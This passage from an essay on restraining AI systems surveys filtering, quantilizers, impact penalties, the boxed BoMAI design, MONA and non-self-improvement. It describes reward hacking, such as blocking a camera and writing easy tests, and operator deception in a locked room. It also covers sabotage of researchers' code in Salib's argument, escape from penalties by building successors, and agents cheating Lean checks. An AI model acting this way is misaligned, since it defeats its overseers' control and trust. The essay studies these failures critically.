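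*DETER* (2026) trains a model on filtered text while a second signal pushes it away from medical knowledge. Without the filtering, ordinary training on medical text would keep teaching the model what the second signal is meant to suppress. Suppressing whole documents made medicine harder to relearn than suppressing only the medical words. The largest model had about 1 billion parameters, and the paper says its results don't establish that the method works on larger models or on real hazards.

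### Working it out, or looking it up

A good enough reasoner might not need its builders to teach it a subject. It could infer the missing facts from facts it already knows, or someone could supply them while it was working.

The second problem affects even small models. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models an "open-book" test, in which an accompanying passage contained the answer to each question, and the models did well. An AI agent that can search the internet can find such passages itself. If the information is that easy to find, a person could find it too, so the AI may add less danger than it seems to. Developers could also make use of the models' ability to learn from what they read, by giving only trusted users' models access to a restricted library. But they would then have to control everything the AI reads, for as long as anyone uses it.

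How much an AI can infer depends on the subject. It can't work out the word for "bread" in a language it has never seen, because people could have chosen any other word, but it can work out whether 333 is prime using arithmetic. Much of science falls between these. An AI that knows chemistry can make good guesses about a reaction it has never read about, but may need an experiment to find out which guess is right. Removing direct references to a fact often isn't enough to prevent an AI from inferring it. A commenter on Byrnes's essay had worked at a company that removed personal details from its customer data well enough to satisfy European law, but later found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people.

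The filtering experiments provide little evidence about whether a strong reasoner could infer the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew as the models got larger. If the larger models had been working out the missing medical knowledge, the gap should have shrunk. That is encouraging, but even their largest model was tiny compared with the general models that now solve research-level mathematics. Most of these tests also measure factual knowledge, and a model could fail them all and still be able to work out a dangerous procedure over several days. A better test would be to filter a subject from the training data of a model near the current frontier and give the model that much time, but training such a model just for a test would be very expensive.

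### Why people are harder to leave out

Each of these experiments removed a fairly narrow subject, and O'Brien and colleagues suspected that this was why filtering worked. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without those documents won't learn the facts. Filtering has been much less successful at stopping models from producing abuse or going along with harmful requests, behaviors that don't require precise knowledge.

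Understanding people is closer to the second kind. The table gives rough judgements for several subjects that builders might want to withhold.

| Subject | Could an AI infer it? | How much ordinary text reveals it? | Do useful jobs need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a rare language | No | Very little | Rarely |
| Laboratory methods for dangerous viruses | Partly | Little | Rarely |
| Medicine | Partly | A moderate amount | Often |
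| What people want, believe and fear | Largely | Nearly all of it | Nearly always |

A list of suspicious terms for one biological hazard flagged about 8% of the documents. No such list would work for human psychology, because almost everything people write reveals something about how they think. A repair manual shows which mistakes its author expects readers to make, and a computer program may contain comments meant to persuade other programmers not to change part of the code. A filter that removed all this would leave hardly any text to train on.

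The AI would also keep learning about its users, because it could infer something about what they want from the orders they give and what they notice from the corrections they make. Restarting it from a saved state before each job would stop this knowledge from building up across jobs, but a single long job might still reveal a lot.

Builders would therefore do better to start without human text than to try to remove the dangerous knowledge from it. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training an AI in a computer-generated virtual world. AlphaFold comes close to what they wanted, but only because biologists had turned a biological problem into one about the positions of atoms. Nobody has found a way to restate most of the jobs that people want a general AI to do in similar terms.

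## Limiting effort, side effects and self-improvement

Builders who can't withhold information from a system can still restrict how it pursues a task. They can make it settle for a good plan instead of the best one, penalize it for side effects, reward it only for what happens in the next few minutes, or stop it from redesigning itself. In each case, they hope the system will do an ordinary job in an ordinary way without their having to list everything it must avoid.

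### Why "good enough" isn't enough

Mild optimization means doing a job well enough and then stopping. The obvious way to get it is to build a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold, but the threshold doesn't rule out plans that go too far. Suppose the threshold for filling the cauldron is a 99% chance of success. Pouring four buckets qualifies, but so does building a second AI that does everything possible to make sure the cauldron is full, and the satisficer's rule doesn't favor the buckets.

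Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts with a probability distribution over actions that the builders trust, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

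For example, suppose that people asked to make money on the stock market would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and that only the most profitable one crashes the market. People would then crash the market 0.1% of the time, while a maximiser would always crash it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so it crashes the market 1% of the time. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top ten and crashes the market 10% of the time.

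The quantilizer can never make an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally. If D(a) is the trusted probability of an action and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does that the utility function leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. The expected harm is

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm under D)

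The bound is therefore 10 times the trusted distribution's expected harm for q = 0.1, and 100 times for q = 0.01. If people doing a job would cause a disaster once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause one at most once in 100,000 attempts, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 10,000. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is or which actions lead to it.

This also deals with the satisficer's problem. If one person in ten million would respond to the order by building a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would build one at most one time in 100,000, no matter how well the maximiser would score.

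Drawing N actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best is easy and has nearly the same effect. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so no action becomes more than N times as likely as before.

### Where quantilizers fail

The bound is only useful if the trusted distribution is already fairly good at the task. If one person in a hundred would write an excellent plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can reliably produce plans that good. But if people would design a working brain-uploading machine once in a trillion attempts, q has to be about one in a trillion, and the bound allows a trillion times the usual harm. Pivotal acts are close to the second case, since people can't already do them.

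Repetition weakens the bound too. Suppose a disastrous plan has six steps, and a person would take each step one time in ten, and so complete the plan one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could take all six with certainty. Its builders can avoid this by having it choose a complete plan at the start, but then they need a trusted distribution over complete plans. MIRI lists repeated games as a weakness, along with situations in which ordinary actions often have extremely good or bad results.

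The assumption that the hidden effects are only harmful also matters. Carey (2019) drops this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* He treats the true value of an action as the stated score plus a hidden part, and assumes only that the hidden part is not too bad on average when people act. The strategy with the best guaranteed result then depends on how large the hidden effects can be.

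| Hidden harms | Hidden benefits | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Limited | A quantilizer |
| Limited | Unlimited | Copying people, or maximising the score |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Copying people |

Hidden benefits cause trouble because they can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden value of +100 and the other half −100, for an average of zero. If the harmful half happens to score higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful actions and loses 100 every time.

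Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line but earned points for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned points for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. He trained the quantilizers on the highest-scoring examples of human play.

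Systems trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these systems every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat copying all the human examples on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying on the other two. One of those was pinball, the only one of the three tasks where quantilizers have a theoretical guarantee. A small q may leave too little data to learn from, since the top 1% of Carey's 380 pinball games is about four games.

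Developers of language models already use a looser version of this idea. When they train a model to earn high ratings from a reward model (a second model that imitates human judgements), it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A common remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from how it behaved before this training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) traces this remedy to earlier work on language models, and its own method lets the model drift further, as long as it stays where the reward model's predictions are still valid. Limiting average drift is weaker than quantilizing, because one rare and terrible answer can become much more likely while the average hardly changes.

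### Charging for side effects

A quantilizer avoids strange actions because people seldom take them. An impact penalty, like the one that stopped the broom after four buckets, works only if the builders have a good way to measure change. A penalty based on the number of atoms moved, for example, would penalize a gust of wind more than a broken vase.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure in 2019 that they called attainable utility preservation. It tracks how well the system *could* achieve a set of other goals, even though nobody has asked it to pursue them. In simplified form, the score of an action is

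R(a) − λ × average of |V(a) − V(nothing)|

R(a) is the ordinary reward for the task. V(a) is how well the system could achieve one of the other goals after taking action a, and V(nothing) is how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing. The average is over all the other goals, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room. The direct route earns 1 but breaks a vase, and the longer route earns 0.9. There are two other goals. The first is to display the vase, which the robot could achieve to a level of 0.8 if it did nothing, but only 0 once the vase is broken. The second is to charge its battery, which neither route affects. The longer route doesn't change the robot's ability to achieve either goal, so it keeps its score of 0.9. The direct route changes that ability by an average of 0.4 across the two goals, so with λ = 1 its score falls to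 0.6 and the robot takes the longer route. If λ were below 0.25, the robot would still break the vase.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses. If the robot disabled its own off-switch, it could achieve both of the other goals more reliably, so it would be penalized for that too. The method therefore directly counters instrumental convergence, because gaining resources or avoiding shutdown changes how well a system could achieve almost any goal.

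This also explains why the other goals don't have to be ones people care about. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals were enough to make the system avoid side effects. A 2020 follow-up used SafeLife, a much more complicated game built on patterns of living cells, and found that a single random goal prevented many side effects with a modest drop in task performance.

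### Compared with what?

"Doing nothing" can mean several things, and most of the known failures come from the choice of which one to use as the baseline. The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the task began. The system is then penalized for any change since the start, including changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind illustrated this with a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. A system using this baseline may take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would change the world. A powerful system with the same fault might try to stop everything within its reach from changing.

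The next baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted. Under that baseline the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the system doesn't interfere. But the system may undo its own good work. In another of the grid worlds, it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Without the system, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as an impact. The system can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to remove the penalty. Similarly, a system that had cured a patient might remove the penalty by making sure she died when she would have died without the cure.

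Krakovna's and Turner's groups both came to favour a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is safely off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so putting it back would count as a new impact. This baseline fixes both failures but has other problems. For example, if a system is driving a car round a bend, doing nothing means crashing, so safe steering counts as a large impact.

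Stuart Armstrong found a more serious gap. The penalty measures only what the original system could achieve, so that system could build a second one with the same goal and let it gather power. If the second system also restrains the original, the original's abilities hardly change and the penalty stays small. A satisficer can escape its restrictions in the same way, by creating another system that doesn't have them.

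Even with a perfect measure of impact, a penalty strong enough to prevent bad side effects might also prevent a pivotal act, because stopping every hostile superintelligence would change what almost anyone could achieve. The builders would have to exempt the intended changes, and deciding which changes those are brings back part of the value identification problem.

### A locked room and a short horizon

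Other restrictions limit how far into the future a system's rewards extend. Taking over the world would take time, so a system that gains nothing from what happens after the next hour has no reason to try, unless trying would bring it rewards within that hour.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) turned this into a design for a general system called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize its reward in the current episode. If anyone tries to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all the episode's remaining rewards are zero.

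Suppose an episode has ten steps and the system expects a reward of 1 at each. If it persuades the operator to leave after step three and do something on its behalf, it gives up seven points. Whatever the operator then achieves outside, even complete control of the planet, comes too late to earn the system any reward. Even if the system is clever enough to see how to take over, it would earn less by trying.

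This reasoning depends on what the system believes its reward is. It might conclude that the reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then increase that number by tricking the operator into having someone alter the memory later. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both beliefs fit all the evidence, so experience can't correct the mistake.

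Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the system favour models of the world that need little memory while an episode is running. The starting weight of a model is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode. With β = 0.1, a model that needs three more cells than another starts with a thousandth of its weight. A model in which events outside the room affect the current rewards has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

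They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the system eventually settles on harmless models approaches one. The proof assumes that the true model of the world is among those the system considers, that harmful models which predict accurately need more memory than harmless ones, and that nobody tampers with the computer. They also found that successful game-playing programs tend to use more memory in larger environments, which is weak evidence for the second assumption.

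The proof guarantees nothing about how the system behaves before it settles down, though Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn that an open door ends its rewards, long before it understands the outside world well enough to make plans there. The design also couldn't run on any real computer, because the system has to compare an enormous range of possible worlds. Cohen and colleagues hope that a practical general AI could later borrow its safety features.

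### Answers that please the operator

A locked room doesn't give the system a reason to tell the truth. The system earns its reward by convincing the operator, who can't always tell whether an answer is right. A commenter on the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* gave the example of an operator who describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. Even if she does, the system earns more reward by saying no, because if it says yes she will leave the room and it will earn nothing more.

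Cohen and colleagues admit that the system might deceive its operators. They think people could safely experiment until they found ways around this, since the deception isn't aimed at anything outside the room. For instance, the operators could start a new episode and ask for the best argument against the previous answer. This seems reasonable for a mathematical proof or a research proposal, which people can take their time to study. It is less reassuring for advice that operators will act on before they discover it is wrong.

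In the same discussion, Christiano objected that a user of such a system would soon fall behind people whose AI advisers had more freedom, because the system gives "answers that look good to a human" rather than answers that are good. This objection concerns usefulness, one half of the double test. However intelligent the system is, its usefulness is limited by how well its operator can judge it within one episode.

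### MONA: judging each step in advance

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea of a short horizon to ordinary machine learning in 2025. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), targets multi-step cheating, in which a system does something early on that looks harmless and collects an undeserved reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so early steps that make later cheating possible become more common. MONA credits an action only with

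immediate reward + approval

where the approval comes from an overseer, either a person or another model, who judges how useful the action looks for the whole task. The overseer thinks about the long term so that the system's training doesn't have to.

In one experiment, an agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in several others. Suppose each box in the hole gives a reward of 1. Blocking the camera gives no immediate reward but might let the agent push in two boxes instead of one, so ordinary training credits that move with a later reward of 2. MONA credits it with only the immediate reward of 0 plus the overseer's approval, and the overseer has no reason to approve of blocking a camera. Agents with ordinary training learned to block the camera,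 while MONA agents pushed in one box and stopped.

Two other experiments used language models. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and it was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass, which raised its reward while the programs got worse. With MONA, an overseer rated the tests before anyone knew whether the program would pass, and the cheating didn't develop. In the second, a model processed loan applications in two steps, under a scoring rule biased with respect to a personal characteristic the model wasn't supposed to use. Ordinary training taught it to pass hints about that characteristic from the first step to the second, and MONA largely prevented this.

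In these experiments, nobody had to detect the cheating or even know that it was possible. But MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering the overseer. Multi-step cheating can also return if the overseer approves steps because similar ones turned out well before, since later rewards then influence training.

A system trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose early steps make no sense to the overseer. Hubinger gives the example of a system that learns to run a business over several years. Under MONA, it would gather money and influence only when an overseer could see why it should. That is safer, but a company might want a system to run its business because it finds strategies that no manager would have thought of.

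### No self-improvement

Builders may also try to limit how much a system changes itself. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that doesn't extensively modify itself. Its power might come instead from running on a very large cluster of computers. In the article's hypothetical example, such a system works out how proteins fold and how to build nanotechnology while people continuously monitor the problems it is trying to solve.

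The restriction would make several other safety problems much easier. People would not have to worry about whether the system's goals would survive a rewrite, and their tools for inspecting it would not suddenly go out of date. But the builders would give up whatever they could have gained from self-improvement, so the plan fails if a less careful project gains more by allowing it.

Intending to build such a system isn't enough to get one. Humans can't rewrite their brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic better than their brains could. An AI that can't change its own code might similarly build a separate program to do some of its thinking. The AI's builders would have to watch for this constantly, and might miss some cases.

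Christiano questioned the category in the comments because he saw no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and AI systems that help design other AI systems. Researchers already use powerful software to build AI, he argued, and the software will improve until people no longer add anything. If people can control one year's systems, using them to help design the next year's doesn't make control much harder. If an AI starts building successors that nobody asked for, people have already lost control of it. He accepted that a ban could matter if progress were so fast that one lapse inside a careful project could produce an uncontrollable rival.

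Yudkowsky replied that AI will probably be much better at making AI more powerful than at making it controllable. His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved itself to some extent, while Lenat had to handle every problem of control. He said ordinary training is not the worrying kind of self-improvement, because people still understand the algorithm afterwards. He thought the restriction could work if a large organisation with a lead could build a powerful AI by running known methods on a vast amount of hardware, without falling behind a smaller organisation that let AI redesign AI.

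Christiano answered that this was a difference of degree. Researchers can test whether a new system is more capable, but may need a person to judge whether it is safe, and people are slow. That makes safety work harder to automate, but he saw no reason to think AI would help with it "not at all".

A hypothetical example shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose that people working without AI would need 12 months to build the next generation of AI and 12 months to learn to control it. If AI makes both kinds of work three times as fast, both take four months, so they still finish at the same time. But if AI makes the building three times as fast and the safety work only 1.2 times as fast, the safety work takes ten months, and the new generation arrives six months before anyone can control it.

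### Would an AI want to improve itself?

The case for this restriction assumes that a capable AI would improve itself if nobody stopped it, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this overlooks a danger to the AI. A more powerful system with different goals threatens its creator, whether the creator is a person or a machine. (He means words like "want" and "fear" as descriptions of how a goal-seeking system would act.)

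Salib thinks an AI that tried to avoid the danger by giving its successor the same goal would face much the same difficulties as people do. For example, an AI that people reward for making paper clips might end up valuing the bending of metal. If it trains a stronger successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and come to value casting. People would get more paper clips, but the first AI would have failed to pass on its goal, and the successor would compete with it for metal. Making exact copies doesn't solve the problem if each copy values only the metal it bends itself.

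Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expects them in that order, from easiest to hardest. Nearly anyone can understand why a more powerful rival might be dangerous, few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", because the systems would wait until they could improve safely. If alignment is easier than self-improvement, the AI wouldn't wait, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

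Salib also suggests that such systems might cooperate to stop people from building something more powerful, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code. He presents this as possibly good for humanity, but a system that secretly sabotages its operators has already escaped the limits a limited AI is meant to have, even if its reasons are good.

The argument also has gaps that Salib partly acknowledges. Better hardware could make an AI faster with less risk to its goals than retraining. People could also improve AI using systems that aren't aware of their own goals, which he regards as a serious danger outside his argument. And an AI that would rather not be replaced may have no control over whether people replace it.

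### AI in the AI laboratories

AI laboratories now use their models to write much of their code and do part of their research. This hasn't yet produced the pause that Salib predicted, but it is a weak test of his reasoning because people assign the work. A model that designs a better training method at an engineer's request isn't deciding whether to create a rival, and it may have no lasting goals that a successor could threaten. A better test would be a capable agent that could improve itself without permission and had goals it tried to protect.

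Christiano's description fits what has happened better than the idea of an AI that one day starts to rewrite itself. Models gradually took over more of the work, and no obvious line separates a programmer's tool from a system that helps design its successor. Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would not help with safety at all looks too strong. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, used a small language model to help filter dangerous biology out of training data. His weaker claim, that AI will help more with capability than with control, could still be right.

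The known-algorithm plan has become harder to follow. A laboratory that gave up AI's help with research would now lose much of its workforce, so it would need an enormous lead or an agreement binding its competitors. Understanding the algorithm also guarantees less than Yudkowsky hoped. Engineers know exactly how they train a neural network, but they can't read most of what it has learned, so a system can consist entirely of known algorithms and still be hard to monitor. Builders can keep a more modest version of the rule, under which no model may start a training run, change its own parameters or copy itself without a person's approval. This leaves people to decide when to build more powerful systems, though it doesn't slow their arrival.

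### General systems under restraint

These methods limit what a system does with its abilities, but none of them makes the system narrow. A quantilizer still has to work out which plans would succeed best, and a system with an impact penalty has to predict how its actions would affect many other goals. BoMAI is supposed to learn enough about the world to propose new cancer research, and Arbital's known-algorithm system is supposed to be able to invent nanotechnology.

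A thief who copied a quantilizer could therefore set q close to zero and have a maximiser. The thief could remove an impact penalty just as easily by setting λ to zero. Undoing MONA would take more work, because the thief would have to retrain the model with ordinary rewards. AlphaFold has no comparable setting, and a thief would have only a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

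## Proposed accomplishments put to the test

Restraining a system is pointless unless there is an important enough job for it to do. People have proposed several such jobs, four of them specific enough to put through the double test.

| Proposal | What the AI does | What should make it safer | What people do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Proves statements that people have written | A small program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI | Run software that provably meets its specification |
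| Biology | Predicts what changes to genes and proteins will do | It learns only from biological data | Make people more intelligent |
| Uploading | Designs a machine that scans human brains and runs them as software | It may not model minds in detail | Let the uploaded researchers solve alignment |
| Alignment research | Invents and tests ways to align AI | It needs ability in only a few fields | Apply the methods to more powerful systems |

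### What AI could prove by late 2026

In the provability oracle dialogue, Alice and Bob assumed that an AI could prove hard theorems and argued about how useful that would be. The assumption is now close to true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from its unreleased general model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company posed roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced results on about one problem in eleven.

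The release also showed why people want proofs that a computer can check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised fourteen more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean.

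Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and thought only seven were relevant. He found only one that had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs that have no Lean version.

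A Lean check verifies only the formal proof, which may differ from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked for the same proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors and Lean accepted the result, but the written proof was still wrong. The paper reports similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five.

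Mathematicians care about this because they want to understand the argument. A user of a provability oracle only wants to know whether the theorem is true, and would destroy the proof anyway. But she does need a strict checker. According to The Next Web, DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14% cheated although their instructions forbade it. Lean lets users skip a step with a keyword and add their own axioms, so a safe checker has to reject both.

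### Theorems worth asking about

Bob complained that his colleagues almost never knew which theorem they wanted to prove. Programmers can know this if they have written a program and a specification, which is an exact description of what the program should do. "This program always meets this specification" is a mathematical statement, and they can choose it before they switch on the AI. The box outputs 1 if it has a valid proof, and they need nothing more to decide whether to install the program.

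People already write such proofs by hand. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a system of 30 million lines, a bit smaller than Linux, would take nearly 70,000 person-years. Automated proof could greatly reduce this work. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours developing the Navier-Stokes solution and 17 hours formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

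The specification then becomes the weak point. Suppose it only requires a program to return a list of numbers in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The specification must also require the program to return the same numbers it received. A human programmer would rarely exploit a gap like this, but a hostile AI that writes both the program and the proof can exploit every gap in the specification. This is roughly why Bob objected to letting the box propose designs.

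Other gaps concern the machine that runs the program. In 2018 researchers described Spectre, an attack that reads secret data by measuring how long a processor takes to perform certain operations. A proof that models the processor without timing can be valid even if the program leaks passwords this way.

One of OpenAI's later claims could make the box less necessary. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a disproof, announced on 26 October, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve satisfiability problems. Alice's box could solve problems of this kind. If the disproof is right and somebody turns it into a practical method, people could solve more of them with an algorithm they understand instead of an untrusted AI. Neither is certain, and a method that is faster in theory can still be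 too slow to use.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed extending this approach from software to AI systems that act in the world. In its design, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect everything relevant, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world behaves like the model. The proof might show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

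In an insulin pump, for example, the world model would contain equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might be that her blood sugar almost never falls to a dangerous level. If the equations leave out alcohol, which can lower blood sugar, the proof is still valid but the patient may be in danger after drinking.

The proved limit is therefore only part of the risk:

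chance of harm ≤ limit from the proof + chance that the model is wrong

Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The builders then know only that the risk is below about 1%. A stronger proof would hardly change that figure, so they should spend their time improving the model.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially led. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI's decisions through only when they came with such a guarantee, and to test it in areas such as electricity supply. By late 2025 it had shifted from training its own AI towards building mathematical tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs about them. This seems sensible because general-purpose AI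 models now produce proofs in large numbers, while world models and specifications still take a lot of human work.

These plans only partly answer the claim that nobody has a use for a provability oracle. Arbital added that MIRI would make the oracle a high-priority line of research if somebody found a use that put humanity on a direct path to winning. Verified software could protect hospitals, power grids and AI laboratories from intruders, which would also make it harder to steal a powerful model. That is a good use, but it doesn't meet Arbital's standard, because it would not stop another company from building a dangerous system on its own computers.

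Using a proof to achieve a pivotal act would require writing a specification that makes the whole world safe and a world model that includes people. This brings back the problem of value identification, but in a formal language, where every omission matters.

AI might help to write both. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suggested that the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, Bob can no longer assume that thinking up theorems is a job for people. But people would have to read and trust an AI-written specification, whereas Alice's box was safe because nobody read anything it wrote.

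Machine-checked proof therefore passes the safety half of the double test more convincingly than almost any other proposal. This holds even when a general model finds the proofs, because the restriction is on what the system can output. On its own, machine-checked proof fails the usefulness half, and the more ambitious versions lose some of that safety.

### Biology for human enhancement

In 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems, but said he might allow one exception for narrow systems trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology. They could not learn from text on the internet, and their training would have to stop before they could talk or plan. He said he would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the halt.

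Yudkowsky and Soares again called for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They named making people smarter as one of the more promising ways to use the time a halt would provide, since smarter researchers might solve the alignment problem, which no one has managed so far. On Arbital, this counts as pivotal only if the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than anyone alive.

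The restriction is unusually easy to check. A collection of DNA sequences and laboratory measurements contains almost nothing about what the system's operators believe or how to persuade them, so builders don't have to remove that knowledge afterwards. Specialised models of DNA and proteins already work well without it.

Whether such a system would be useful enough depends on how much intelligence biology can add. The simplest method is to create several embryos and implant the one with the best genetic prediction. The expected gain in IQ points is

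gain = r × s × m

Here s measures how much embryos from the same parents differ in the genes that affect IQ, and is about 7.5 points. The best embryo is typically m standard deviations above the average, where m is 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred. The accuracy of the prediction, r, runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

With ten embryos and a perfect prediction, the gain is about 11.5 IQ points, the figure Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave in 2014. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the predictions then available would add only about 2.5 points. A better biology model can make predictions more accurate, but the gain can't exceed about 11.5 points unless people also create more embryos.

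A family might value a gain of 11.5 points a great deal, but it would not usually produce someone smarter than everyone alive. That would probably take editing a very large number of genes at once, or several rounds of selection among cells in a laboratory before anyone creates a child. AI could help by finding which genetic differences cause higher intelligence and designing more accurate editing tools. People would still have to show that the result was safe, and they could not fully measure its effect on intelligence until the children grew up.

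This makes the plan very slow. A child born in 2030 would not turn 25 until 2055, too late for researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years. Treating adults would be faster, but many of the relevant genes probably have most of their effect while the brain is developing. The plan would therefore work only if something else held back AI for decades, which explains why Yudkowsky offered it as an exception to a halt rather than a substitute for one.

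Leaving out human text also does nothing to prevent misuse. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI models of DNA to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked. The training data excluded viruses that infect humans, but somebody else could add them. Such misuse is a serious danger, but a more familiar one than an AI that pursues its own plans, and governments have some experience controlling access to dangerous pathogens.

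The enhanced people would also be free to choose their work, so some might solve alignment while others might join AI companies and make the danger arrive sooner. The biology exception is probably the safest of the four proposals. It could also be useful enough, but only if people first secure a very long delay by other means.

### Uploading fifty researchers

Uploading would avoid that delay. If a behaviourist genie built the machine in Arbital's example, fifty researchers would run at 10,000 times normal speed.

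| Calendar time | Time each researcher lives through | Total research time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 years | 57 person-years |
| 1 day | 27 years | about 1,370 person-years |
| 30 days | 821 years | about 41,000 person-years |
| 1 year | 10,000 years | 500,000 person-years |

Even if a rival was only six months behind, each uploaded researcher would have 5,000 years to think. But uploading speeds up only the work they do in their heads or simulated offices. If they trained an AI model on ordinary computers for 30 minutes, the wait would feel like 208 days to them. If an outside colleague took one minute to answer a question, it would feel like about a week. They could slow themselves down while they waited, but they would lose part of their advantage. Uploading therefore helps most if people can solve alignment largely by thinking, and less if it needs many experiments.

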